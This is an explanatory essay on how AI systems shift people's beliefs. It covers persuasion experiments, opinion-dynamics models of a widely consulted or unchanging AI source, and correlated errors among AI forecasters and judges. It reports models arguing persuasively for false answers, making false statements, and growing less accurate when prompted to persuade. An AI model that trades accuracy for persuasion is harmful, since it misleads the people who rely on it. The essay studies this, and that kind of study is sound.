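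A simple explanation is possible even if arguments for true answers are no more persuasive than arguments for false ones. Suppose everyone either knows the answer or guesses, with an even chance of being right. For 70.2% to be right overall, 40.4% must know the answer, 29.8% must guess right and 29.8% must guess wrong. If the people who knew never changed their minds, Claude would have changed the minds of 41% of those who guessed wrong and 51% of those who guessed right, so the truth would have had no advantage among people who didn't already know the answer.

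Jones and colleagues found something similar when they measured confidence. Their participants answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. When an AI adviser disagreed with participants, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 71% if it was false. This gap was about 1 percentage point among people who had been 50% confident and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. It widened because the chance of being persuaded fell more for people who were initially right (from 82% to 60%) than for people who were initially wrong (from 83% to 77%).

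The truth therefore had an advantage in these experiments mostly because people who already knew something resisted persuasion. That resistance helps a crowd keep the knowledge it has, but it gives an AI that argues for the truth little advantage among people who are unsure, who are probably the most likely to ask. High confidence wasn't a reliable sign of knowledge either. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

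Even this advantage may come from the model arguing for the answer it already favours, rather than from that answer being true. In the AI conversations, the true answer was also the one the model would have given if asked neutrally. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, a 2025 paper on debates between models, reports that models were more persuasive when defending positions they already favoured, although people tended to rate their arguments for the opposite positions higher in quality. If this explains the advantage, a model that is wrong by default, or that a developer has deliberately skewed, would have the same advantage when arguing for its errors.

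People could also protect themselves by learning which advisers to trust. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, an AI that had been either right or wrong four times in a row tried to talk people out of a correct answer they were confident about. When people had seen the correct answers after each earlier conversation, the AI that had been wrong succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the AI that had been right. Without that feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers followed Claude's wrong advice slightly less as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per question. Such learning offers some protection, but people who ask a chatbot about politics or their diet rarely find out promptly whether it was right.

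### More persuasive and less accurate

A campaign can ask an AI to be persuasive without telling it to lie. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports a study in which 19 models, asked to be persuasive, discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, assessed 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them accurate.

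Several methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. It also reduced the share of accurate claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers also had open models generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

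The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, up from 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate, up from 16%. Inaccurate claims therefore rose from about one to about seven per conversation, but accurate claims also rose, from about five to about 16.

The inaccurate claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims, rather than the cause of the persuasion. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, having more inaccurate ones wasn't associated with more persuasion. Telling one model to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't inevitable, because among models the researchers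 trained for conversation in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

All these figures describe the accuracy of the models' claims. Like other experiments on political attitudes, these studies can't show whether the participants' own views became more accurate.

### Conversations without a persuasive goal

In most everyday use, nobody has told the chatbot to persuade anyone. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied a situation closer to this in *DeliberationBench*. Most of their 4,088 American participants talked about a policy topic with one of six models acting as a discussion partner, while a control group chatted about travel. The researchers then compared the changes in opinion with those from earlier deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials,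 questions competing experts and talks in small groups before giving their opinions again.

Proposals that gained support after deliberation also tended to gain it after the chatbot conversations, and the control group showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects. Deliberation brought the average views of Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a ten-point scale, while the chatbots left the gap roughly unchanged.

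This is encouraging, but agreement with a deliberative poll is weaker evidence than agreement with established facts. A quiz answer is right or wrong however people arrive at it, whereas a poll records what people concluded after a fair procedure, which can still lead them to a mistake. The poll's organizers choose the experts and the briefing materials, and if the models learned from much the same expert writing, they could agree with the poll even where both are wrong.

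Disagreement with a poll's result is hard to interpret too. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot might move people away from the result by giving them better information, and that penalizing the model for this would be a mistake. The correlation is also calculated across all the proposals, so the chatbots could have moved people in the wrong direction on some of them.

Models seem to be fairly accurate when they argue for a true position. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 made a false statement in 5% of the conversations where it argued for a true answer, compared with 35% for human advisers. When it had to argue for a false answer, it made a false statement in 96% of conversations. So in ordinary use, AI persuasion could well improve people's beliefs, but this depends on what the operator asks for and what the developer allows.

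### What people pass on

A belief affects other people only when someone expresses it. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after talking to the AI, and said how likely they would be to post it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After the AI argued for the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking had about three times as large an effect on what people would post as promotion did.

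Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they post than about what they believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. Debunking made people less willing to promote a theory even when it didn't lower their belief in it.

The posts were hypothetical, and people may behave differently on their real accounts. If the result holds up, true beliefs have an advantage when people talk to each other that they mostly lack when an AI talks to people. Bob can only average what Ann tells him, so an AI that convinces Ann of a conspiracy theory will have less effect on Bob if she keeps it to herself. This might not protect Bob from false beliefs that people aren't embarrassed to repeat, such as a wrong figure for what a policy costs.

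## What one lasting source does to a network of opinions

When Ann repeats an AI's argument to Bob, he may pass it on to Cy. Ann may later hear it from Cy and mistake it for independent support. DeGroot averaging shows how much of a society's final belief comes from the AI when beliefs circulate like this.

### When a large society reaches the truth

Golub and Jackson's proof that a large society can reach the truth assumes that everyone starts with an estimate that is right on average but contains an independent error. Each error has at least some minimum variance, so nobody starts out knowing the answer. Under these assumptions, the consensus converges on the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member shrinks to zero as the society grows.

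If everyone is equally reliable, the variance of the consensus is the variance of one person's error times the sum of the squared influences. Because influences add up to 1, that sum can't exceed the largest influence. Suppose each error again has a variance of 400. If nobody has more than 1% of the influence, the variance of the consensus is at most 4, so the typical miss is at most 2. If nobody has more than 0.01%, the typical miss is at most 0.2. But if one person keeps 10% of the influence however large the society becomes, that person's error always contributes 0.1² × 400 = 4 to the variance.

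A society fails this test if it has a prominent group, which is a group of limited size that gets at least a fixed share of everyone else's attention, directly or through other people. Suppose ten commentators get 10% of the attention of everyone else in a country. The truth is 0, the commentators all believe 1, and everyone else believes 0. The consensus will then equal the commentators' combined influence, s. After one round, everyone else has moved to at least 0.1. Even if the commentators have all dropped to 0 by then, the consensus must be at least 0.1 × (1 − s). So s is at least 0.1 × (1 − s), which means it is at least 1/11. The commentators therefore have at least 9% of the influence, however large the country is.

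Someone can also dominate without getting much direct attention. Suppose people stand in a long line, and each gives 80% of their attention to the person directly ahead and 20% to the person behind. The first person gives the 80% to their own opinion. Nobody gets more attention from others than one person has to give, yet each person has a quarter of the influence of the person directly ahead. The first person therefore has 75% of the influence, even in a line of a million people. Golub and Jackson call this a lack of dispersion, because the few people at the front ignore almost all of society.

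A lack of balance, in which a small group gets far more attention than it gives, can also keep a society from reaching the truth. Golub and Jackson prove that a society with both balance and dispersion reaches the truth, and that neither is enough alone.

The theorem also assumes that everyone starts with some information. Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2021) dropped that assumption in *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents*. In their version, people with no opinion adopt the first one they hear and only then start averaging. A person's influence depends mainly on how many others first hear about the subject from them, with well-connected people counting for more. In their simulations on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, an average of 22.4% of the information was lost, and 34.4% when the informed people were clustered together. On a subject that most people first hear about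 from an AI, the AI could have a large influence even if people pay it little attention afterwards.

### One AI that everyone consults

An AI with many users is an obvious source of imbalance, and its influence is easy to calculate. Suppose people pay equal attention to each other, so that talk alone would leave their average unchanged. In each round, everyone takes a share b of their updated opinion from an AI and the rest from the population. The AI's opinion moves a share e of the way towards the population's average, perhaps because its developer updates it to reflect what people think. Writing m for the population's average and a for the AI's opinion:

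m(t+1) = (1 − b)m(t) + ba(t)

a(t+1) = (1 − e)a(t) + em(t)

Multiply the first line by e and the second by b, then add them. The terms containing b × e cancel, leaving:

em(t+1) + ba(t+1) = em(t) + ba(t)

This total never changes, so it is the same at the start as at the end, when the population and the AI have both reached the consensus c. That gives (b + e)c = em(0) + ba(0), or:

c = [em(0) + ba(0)] / (b + e)

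The AI's influence is b/(b + e). The table shows the result for a population that starts at an average of 100 and an AI that starts at 130.

| AI weight b | Weight e on the population | AI's influence | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.8% | 101.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | one half | 115 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | five sixths | 125 |
| 0.05 | 0 | all of it | 130 |

The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, because each new person brings one more opinion but also gives the AI one more listener. In the first row, the population's average completely replaces the AI's opinion every round, yet the AI still has 4.8% of the influence. In a population of 10,000, that is 500 times an ordinary member's influence.

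The AI's influence depends only on the ratio of b to e. If people relied on the AI a hundred times less than in the second row, at b = 0.0005, and its opinion also adjusted a hundred times more slowly, it would still have half the influence. Golub and Jackson make this point about a central person whom everyone else hears. That person's influence can persist even if each follower's attention to them shrinks towards zero, as long as their attention to the followers shrinks at least as fast.

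Agreement would take longer in that case, but speed is a poor guide to accuracy. If everyone copies one person, they agree at once and are only as accurate as that person was. A large society agrees very slowly but gets the right answer when everyone puts nearly all their weight on their own current view and spreads the rest evenly.

For a widely used chatbot, e is probably small compared with b. The chatbot may concede a point to one user, but the same unchanged model answers the next. Its general position changes mainly when the developer changes it, and the developer may not want to follow public opinion. When a developer retrains a model on what people write, some of that writing may already reflect the model's earlier output. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) analyses this loop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) instead models an AI that adapts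 to each user. Its position follows the user's own past values, so it pulls people back towards what they used to think.

### A source that never changes

At e = 0 the AI is a fixed source, and the formula gives it all the influence. Everyone ends up at its opinion, whatever they believed at the start, because each round dilutes people's original information while the AI repeats the same opinion with the same weight. The population's distance from the AI's position shrinks by a share b each round, so at b = 0.05 half the gap closes in about 14 rounds (0.95¹⁴ = 0.49) and nine tenths in 45. A smaller b leads to the same result more slowly, with half the gap closing in 69 rounds at b = 0.01.

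The source can sway people it never reaches directly. Take the earlier network, in which Ann splits her attention between Bob and Cy, and Bob listens only to Ann. When all three averaged, they settled on 102. Now suppose Cy stays at 150. Ann and Bob start at 80 and 100, get to 141.25 and 143.75 by the sixth round, and eventually both reach 150, although Bob never hears from Cy. *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021) shows that a single such "bot" eventually brings everyone to its opinion in any finite connected network where people average their neighbours' opinions. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves a similar result for people who reveal their opinions only through random yes-or-no actions.

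Sociologists studied sources with fixed opinions decades before chatbots. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) describes a model by Taylor in which sources such as the mass media have constant opinions and people differ in how much each source persuades them. If everyone hears from at least one source, directly or through others, the sources determine where opinions settle, and people's starting opinions have no effect.

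This is hard to believe as a forecast. Newspapers have kept the same editorial line for generations without converting whole countries. One reason is that they have rivals, and fixed sources that disagree can keep a population divided. Another is that events may change both the subject and the truth about it along the way. A round has no fixed length, but if each takes a month, 14 rounds last just over a year. Even with no rivals and plenty of time, a newspaper might not win everyone over, because its readers keep returning to opinions of their own.

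### What an anchor changes

Anchored averaging adds this. The earlier rule for one person with an anchor weight λ also holds for the population's average:

m(t+1) = λm(0) + ba + (1 − λ − b)m(t)

It stops moving when m(t+1) equals m(t), which gives:

final average = [λm(0) + ba] / (λ + b)

With λ = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the AI's position has a weight of 0.05/0.25, or one fifth, in the final average. A population that starts at 100 and hears an AI argue for 130 settles at 106 and stays there, however long the AI keeps arguing.

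The anchor keeps the AI's push from accumulating indefinitely because its pull grows as people move away from where they started. In the first round, the AI moves the average up by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points, and the anchor doesn't pull it back yet. At 106, the average stops rising because the AI pulls it up by 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 points per round and the anchor pulls it down by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Without an anchor, each push adds to the last and nothing opposes it.

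| Anchor weight λ | AI's share of the final average | Final average | Rounds to get halfway there | Total shift ÷ first-round shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 130 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 83% | 125 | 12 | 16.7 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 115 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 106 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 102.7 | 1 | 1.8 |

All five populations move by the same 1.5 points in the first round. The AI's share, b/(b + λ), has the same form as its influence in the unanchored model, with λ in place of e. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) explains the resemblance by showing that anchored averaging is equivalent to a model in which each person's original opinion is a fixed leader. An anchored person therefore has two fixed sources, the AI and their own original opinion.

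Anchored people also limit how far the AI moves everyone else. Suppose a quarter of the population has an anchor weight of 0.8 and the rest have none, and everyone still gives the AI a weight of 0.05 and the remainder to the population's average. The average again settles at 106. The anchored quarter end up at 102.4 and the others at 107.2, rather than 130, because they keep talking to people who have barely moved. In this model, a fixed source brings everyone to its own opinion only if nobody is anchored.

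So far the anchor has not moved. But *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) defines it as a person's opinion at the start of a discussion, so a person who has several discussions could have a new anchor each time. Razaq and Altafini study this "concatenated" version, in which each discussion starts from the final opinions of the previous one. An anchor that resets after every discussion slows a fixed source but doesn't stop it. With the same weights as before, the first discussion takes the average from 100 to 106, the second to 110.8 and the third to 114.6. Half the gap has closed by the fourth, and after ten the average is almost 127.

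### Evidence about anchors

How much a persistent AI could change public opinion therefore depends on whether people have anchors and how easily those anchors move. Proskurnikov and Tempo report that experiments with small and medium-sized groups have supported anchored averaging, while many other models of opinion lack such support. These experiments are good evidence that people hold on to their original opinions during a discussion, but weaker evidence that they will still be anchored to them a year later.

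Banerjee and colleagues cite several experiments in which people's learning looked more like DeGroot averaging than like the ideal statistical use of what they heard. These results aren't evidence against anchors, because neither of the rules being compared included one. People may also have weaker anchors when they share numbers in a laboratory than when they discuss immigration.

Reluctance to change one's mind differs from an anchor, which pulls people back to the opinion they started with. *Opinion Dynamics*, a review by Starnini and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants who saw another person's answer could keep their own, adopt the other or compromise. Keeping their own was the most common choice. If people responded to an AI only one time in ten, its effective weight would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, and a fixed source would need about 139 rounds to close half the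 gap. The gap would still close, because people would be holding on to their current opinion, which would include each small change they had already made.

Only opinions measured after the persuasion stops can show such a pull. In the follow-up described earlier, about 15% of the AI's original effect remained after five to ten months. An anchor would cause this fading, but so could forgetting or hearing the other side. The remaining 15% might mean the anchor moved a little. If each discussion moved the anchor by 15% of the shift in opinion it caused, a fixed source with the weights above would close half the gap in 23 discussions, compared with four if the anchor moved by the full shift. That would still be a large effect for something people use every week, but it depends on the 15% being permanent, which nobody has shown.

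The effects haven't visibly built up much with longer exposure either. Eight weeks of hidden arguments from a chatbot barely changed people's views, though it is unclear how many arguments they heard. The review also describes three-month experiments on Facebook and Instagram feeds around the 2020 US election. One reduced content from politically like-minded sources and another reduced reshared content, and neither made attitudes less polarized. These results are consistent with strong anchors, but also with people giving their feeds little weight. Meta was also taking special measures against misinformation at the time, so the feeds weren't typical.

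Simulations show that the arithmetic can still hold when agents exchange opinions in ordinary language. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), populations of language models wrote their opinions to one another, and their wording slightly distorted what they were meant to express. When the distortions leaned one way, they built up in unanchored populations until the models confidently agreed on something wrong. Anchored populations moved much less. The researchers set the models' anchors, so the simulations don't measure how strong people's anchors are.

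### Forceful people who still listen a little

A source that never changes its opinion is an extreme case. *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) studies "forceful" agents, such as media outlets and political leaders, who influence others much more than others influence them but are still swayed a little by the people around them.

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, people meet in pairs at random. When two ordinary people meet and exchange views, both adopt the average of their beliefs. Someone who meets a forceful agent may instead adopt most of that agent's belief, while the agent's own belief stays the same. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the whole society reaches a consensus if every forceful agent occasionally learns from someone. Without forceful agents, the consensus is always the average of the starting beliefs, which in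 this model is the truth. The consensus also depends on who happened to meet whom first when there are forceful agents.

Acemoglu and colleagues also limit how far forceful agents can distort the expected result:

distance from equal influence ≤ F / g

F is the average amount of forceful influence per person. The spectral gap, g, measures how quickly opinions mix across the network. In a well-mixed society, a forceful agent hears from people who have absorbed everyone else's views, which moderates its own opinion before that opinion spreads far, but in a divided society it may hear mostly from people it has already influenced.

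In one example, six people form two clusters of three, joined by a single link. If one person is forceful across that link, each member of that person's cluster has 20.8% of the expected influence and each member of the other cluster has 12.5%. The two ordinary members of the first cluster gain as much as the forceful one because the three pool their views before the forceful member passes them on. If the forceful link is inside a cluster instead, the forceful person has 19.7%, the person they influence has 13.7%, and the other four each keep the 16.7% that an equal split would give them. Forcefulness therefore distorts the society more when it acts across a bottleneck.

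In one kind of well-mixed network, the distortion disappears as the society grows if the number of forceful agents and the influence each can exert stay fixed. A persuasive neighbour meets this condition, because fifty listeners are a tiny share of a country. An AI that supplies 5% of everyone's updated opinion doesn't, because its reach grows with the population and F stays the same. Good mixing therefore protects much better against loud individuals than against a single adviser that everyone uses.

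### If people change whom they trust

In all these models, people's weights never change. Golub and Jackson admit that this assumption is rigid, and suggest that a society could learn quite efficiently if most people began to ignore stubborn or insular groups. Someone who notices that an AI never changes its position, or that it is repeatedly wrong, can stop consulting it.

How much this helps depends on how quickly trust falls. Suppose an unanchored population starts at b = 0.05 and the weight falls by 10% each round. A fixed source then closes only about 40% of the gap, and the average stops near 112 instead of reaching 130. If the weight fell more slowly, as 0.05 divided by the number of the round, the source would eventually close the whole gap, but closing half of it would take more than 500,000 rounds. Even a modest loss of trust can therefore prevent a fixed source from taking over,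 or delay it beyond any period that matters.

People would first have to notice a reason to lose trust. In the experiments with AI advisers described earlier, only participants who saw the correct answers after each conversation clearly learned to resist an AI that had been wrong. A chatbot's stubbornness may also be hard to notice, since each user sees only their own conversations and the chatbot can sound accommodating without changing its overall position.

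People could also resist by ignoring small differences. Amir and colleagues propose a rule under which people change their opinion only if it differs from their neighbours' average by more than a set tolerance, and then only enough to bring it within the tolerance. Suppose a long line of people all start at 100, the tolerance is 2, and a bot at one end stays at 130. The three people nearest the bot settle at 116.5, 107 and 101.5, and nobody else moves. Under DeGroot averaging, everyone would end up at 130.

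Amir and colleagues' guarantee covers networks where each person has a limited number of neighbours, so it doesn't cover an AI that everyone consults, but applying the rule to one gives a similar result. With b = 0.05, an AI at 130 initially pulls people at 100 by 1.5 points. People with a tolerance of 2 would ignore it, while those with a tolerance of 1 would move to 110 and stop. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026) also finds that a single bot shifts the network only if it is strong enough, in a model where people's memories fade. It is unclear whether people behave like this, but if they do, a small enough push won't accumulate even without an anchor.

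People might also trust a source less the further its views are from their own. The evidence reviewed in *Opinion Dynamics* is mixed. In the experiment where most participants kept their answers, whether they did so depended on how their confidence compared with the other person's, not on how far apart the answers were. In another, on wealth redistribution, people's opinions converged more with those of peers they felt close to. If people discount distant sources, an AI with extreme views would lose its audience, while a slightly biased one would keep its audience and might gain trust as users' opinions moved closer to its own.

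## When several AI advisers make the same mistakes

Someone who doubts a chatbot can ask another one, but if both are wrong about the same things, the second opinion adds little information and can make the person more confident in a mistake. A society whose members use several competing chatbots is therefore less protected from the errors of any one of them when the chatbots make the same mistakes.

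### The effective number of sources

Error correlation, r, measures how strongly two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Suppose each of n advisers makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of their average is:

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m independent advisers would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent advisers that would be as informative as the correlated ones:

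effective number of sources = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Three advisers with r = 0.77 are equivalent to 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent advisers. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even a thousand such advisers would be equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones.

| Error correlation r | 3 advisers | 10 advisers | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
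| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Suppose everyone in a large population adopts the answers of one AI, whose errors have a standard deviation of 20. The population's average answer is then typically off by 20. If people instead divide equally among three equally accurate AIs whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, the typical error falls only to 18.4. If the AIs' errors were independent, it would fall to 11.5. Competition between AI companies therefore doesn't protect a society much if their products make similar mistakes.

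The formula assumes all the advisers' errors have the same variance. If one adviser is much better than another, averaging the two can be worse than using the better one alone. When their errors have standard deviations of 10 and 20 and a correlation of 0.77, the error of their average has a variance of 202, about twice the better adviser's 100.

The formula also leaves out shared bias. If three advisers are each 10 too high on average but their errors otherwise vary independently, those errors have zero correlation.

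### Correlated votes

Correlation weakens majority voting too. Philip Boland in 1989 and Krishna Ladha in 1992 extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that correlation multiplies the variance of the number of correct votes by 1 + (n − 1)r, the same factor as for averages.

However, the effective number is a poor guide to how often a majority will be right. Suppose 101 voters would each be right 60% of the time on their own, but each has a 30% chance of copying an AI that is also right 60% of the time. The correlation between any two votes is only 0.3² = 0.09, so by the formula the 101 votes are worth about ten independent ones. A group of 11 independent voters would be right about 75% of the time, but this group is right only about 62% of the time. When the AI is wrong, each voter is right with probability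 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so the majority is usually wrong too. As the group grows, its accuracy falls towards the AI's 60%.

If each voter's chance of copying were below one sixth, voters would still be right more than half the time when the AI was wrong, and the majority in a large enough group would overrule it. Copying can therefore do very little harm to a large group until it passes a threshold, beyond which the AI effectively decides the vote.

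Correlation between advisers' votes doesn't always make a majority less accurate. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, describe three advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on half of the questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none is right on 20%. Their votes have a correlation of about 0.52, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% if the votes were independent.

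Advisers can also make the same mistakes without copying anyone, because the same evidence misleads them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between Condorcet's two main assumptions, that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Votes may be independent once everything that influences all the voters is held fixed, but some of those influences will be misleading, and then most voters are more likely to be wrong than right.

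Suppose each adviser is right 75% of the time on four fifths of questions and 20% of the time on the rest, where the evidence is misleading. Each adviser is then right 64% of the time overall. A very large panel would get nearly all of the first kind right and nearly all of the second kind wrong, so its accuracy would approach 80%. Adding advisers here raises the panel's overall accuracy but lowers its accuracy on the questions with misleading evidence.

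### Three models and a forecasting community

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Each error was the probability the model gave to yes minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's correlated with theirs at 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77. Excluding 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average correlation. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

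Spiro concludes that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. But the formula gives 1.2 for three models, and 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of models.

Some of this correlation would appear even if the models shared no misconceptions, because their errors are all measured against the same outcomes. If two people independently forecast coin tosses by giving random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86, because both forecasts are too low whenever the coin lands heads and too high whenever it lands tails. The measured correlation of 0.77 means that averaging the three models would barely reduce their squared error. But it doesn't measure how much of that error comes from shared mistakes and how much comes from chance that nobody could have predicted.

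Much of the error was avoidable. The Metaculus community's average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model, although the community could follow the news as the questions unfolded. Spiro also cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. A fair comparison would need individual people's errors on the same questions.

The second study tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Spiro compared the community's forecasts shortly before the launch with its first forecasts after 1 February 2023. The community's forecasts had shifted towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20 between the size of the shift and the initial gap between the two. But this could have happened because people and models were both right about where events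 were heading. After Spiro controlled for movement towards the actual outcome, the community had moved only 2.3% of the way towards the models, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

That 2.3% is an AI weight of 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If the true weight was 0.023, a study of this size would have only a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect such a weight reliably, but the study's own standard error implies that it would take about 1,300. The result can't rule out a weight of 0.05, which could matter a great deal if people kept consulting the models.

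AI also had little chance to affect the forecasts in this study. February 2023 was only two months after ChatGPT's launch. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and the community forecast is a median, which may hardly move if only a few people copy an AI. Spiro also had to use later models to approximate ChatGPT's answers.

In the third study, Spiro compared human and AI errors across five subjects. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the two were correlated at 0.87. On technology questions, for example, people and models both overestimated the chance of a yes by about 25 percentage points. On questions that resolved later, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what we would expect if people were picking up the models' errors.

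Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from the text they were trained on. If that is right, asking an AI is a poor way to catch mistakes that people already make. But the evidence is weak. Each correlation rests on five points, the later period had only about 60 questions, and the change between periods was not statistically significant. People and models were also judged against the same outcomes, and the earlier period had only 16 technology questions, so a few surprising results could have made both look wrong in the same direction.

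### Newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and researchers have since measured correlations among much newer models. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of the five models tested, but its forecasts were less like the others'. Removing it from the best five-forecast team lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1. With so few questions, the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

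In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.94. This partly reflects agreement about which teams were better, because the correlation is between forecasts rather than errors. Still, averaging the forecasts improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047, when the models' scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546.

Most recent measurements come from panels of AI judges, models that assess answers or claims. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. On one dataset, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The correlation between their errors was 0.56 on that dataset and 0.60 on a second, where they were less accurate.

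Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities, a task closer to those in which a crowd's guesses are averaged.

| Advisers | Error correlation | Effective number |
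|---|---|---|
| Spiro, three models forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error*, 30 numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli, nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ten judges built from five smaller models | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend over time. But on every task, the panel was equivalent to a much smaller panel of independent advisers.

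The fact that some questions are hard for everyone explains little of the correlation in these experiments. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the smaller models had found each question, the correlation among leading models barely changed on the first dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the second. Kohli estimated how accurate nine independent judges with the same strengths and weaknesses would be, and found that differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset.

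Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. The leading models in the first dataset had an average error correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three versions of Gemini. Each of Kohli's three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different families. The largest gain came from adding a second judge whose errors differed most from the first's.

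Adding weaker models can make a panel more diverse, but their independence is useful only if they are accurate enough. On Hossain and colleagues' first dataset, the errors of leading and smaller models had a correlation of only 0.07, and a mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone. On the second dataset, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

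A panel can also do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while the majority was right on only 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The panel could still have been a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know in advance which model was best.

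Better ways of combining votes could help in principle. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that in some cases, treating correlated judges as independent leaves a fixed error rate no matter how many judges are added, even if each is better than chance. If the dependence between judges is known, a method that uses it can reduce the error rate towards zero. But in Kohli's tests, the established methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

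### Why independent advisers look divided

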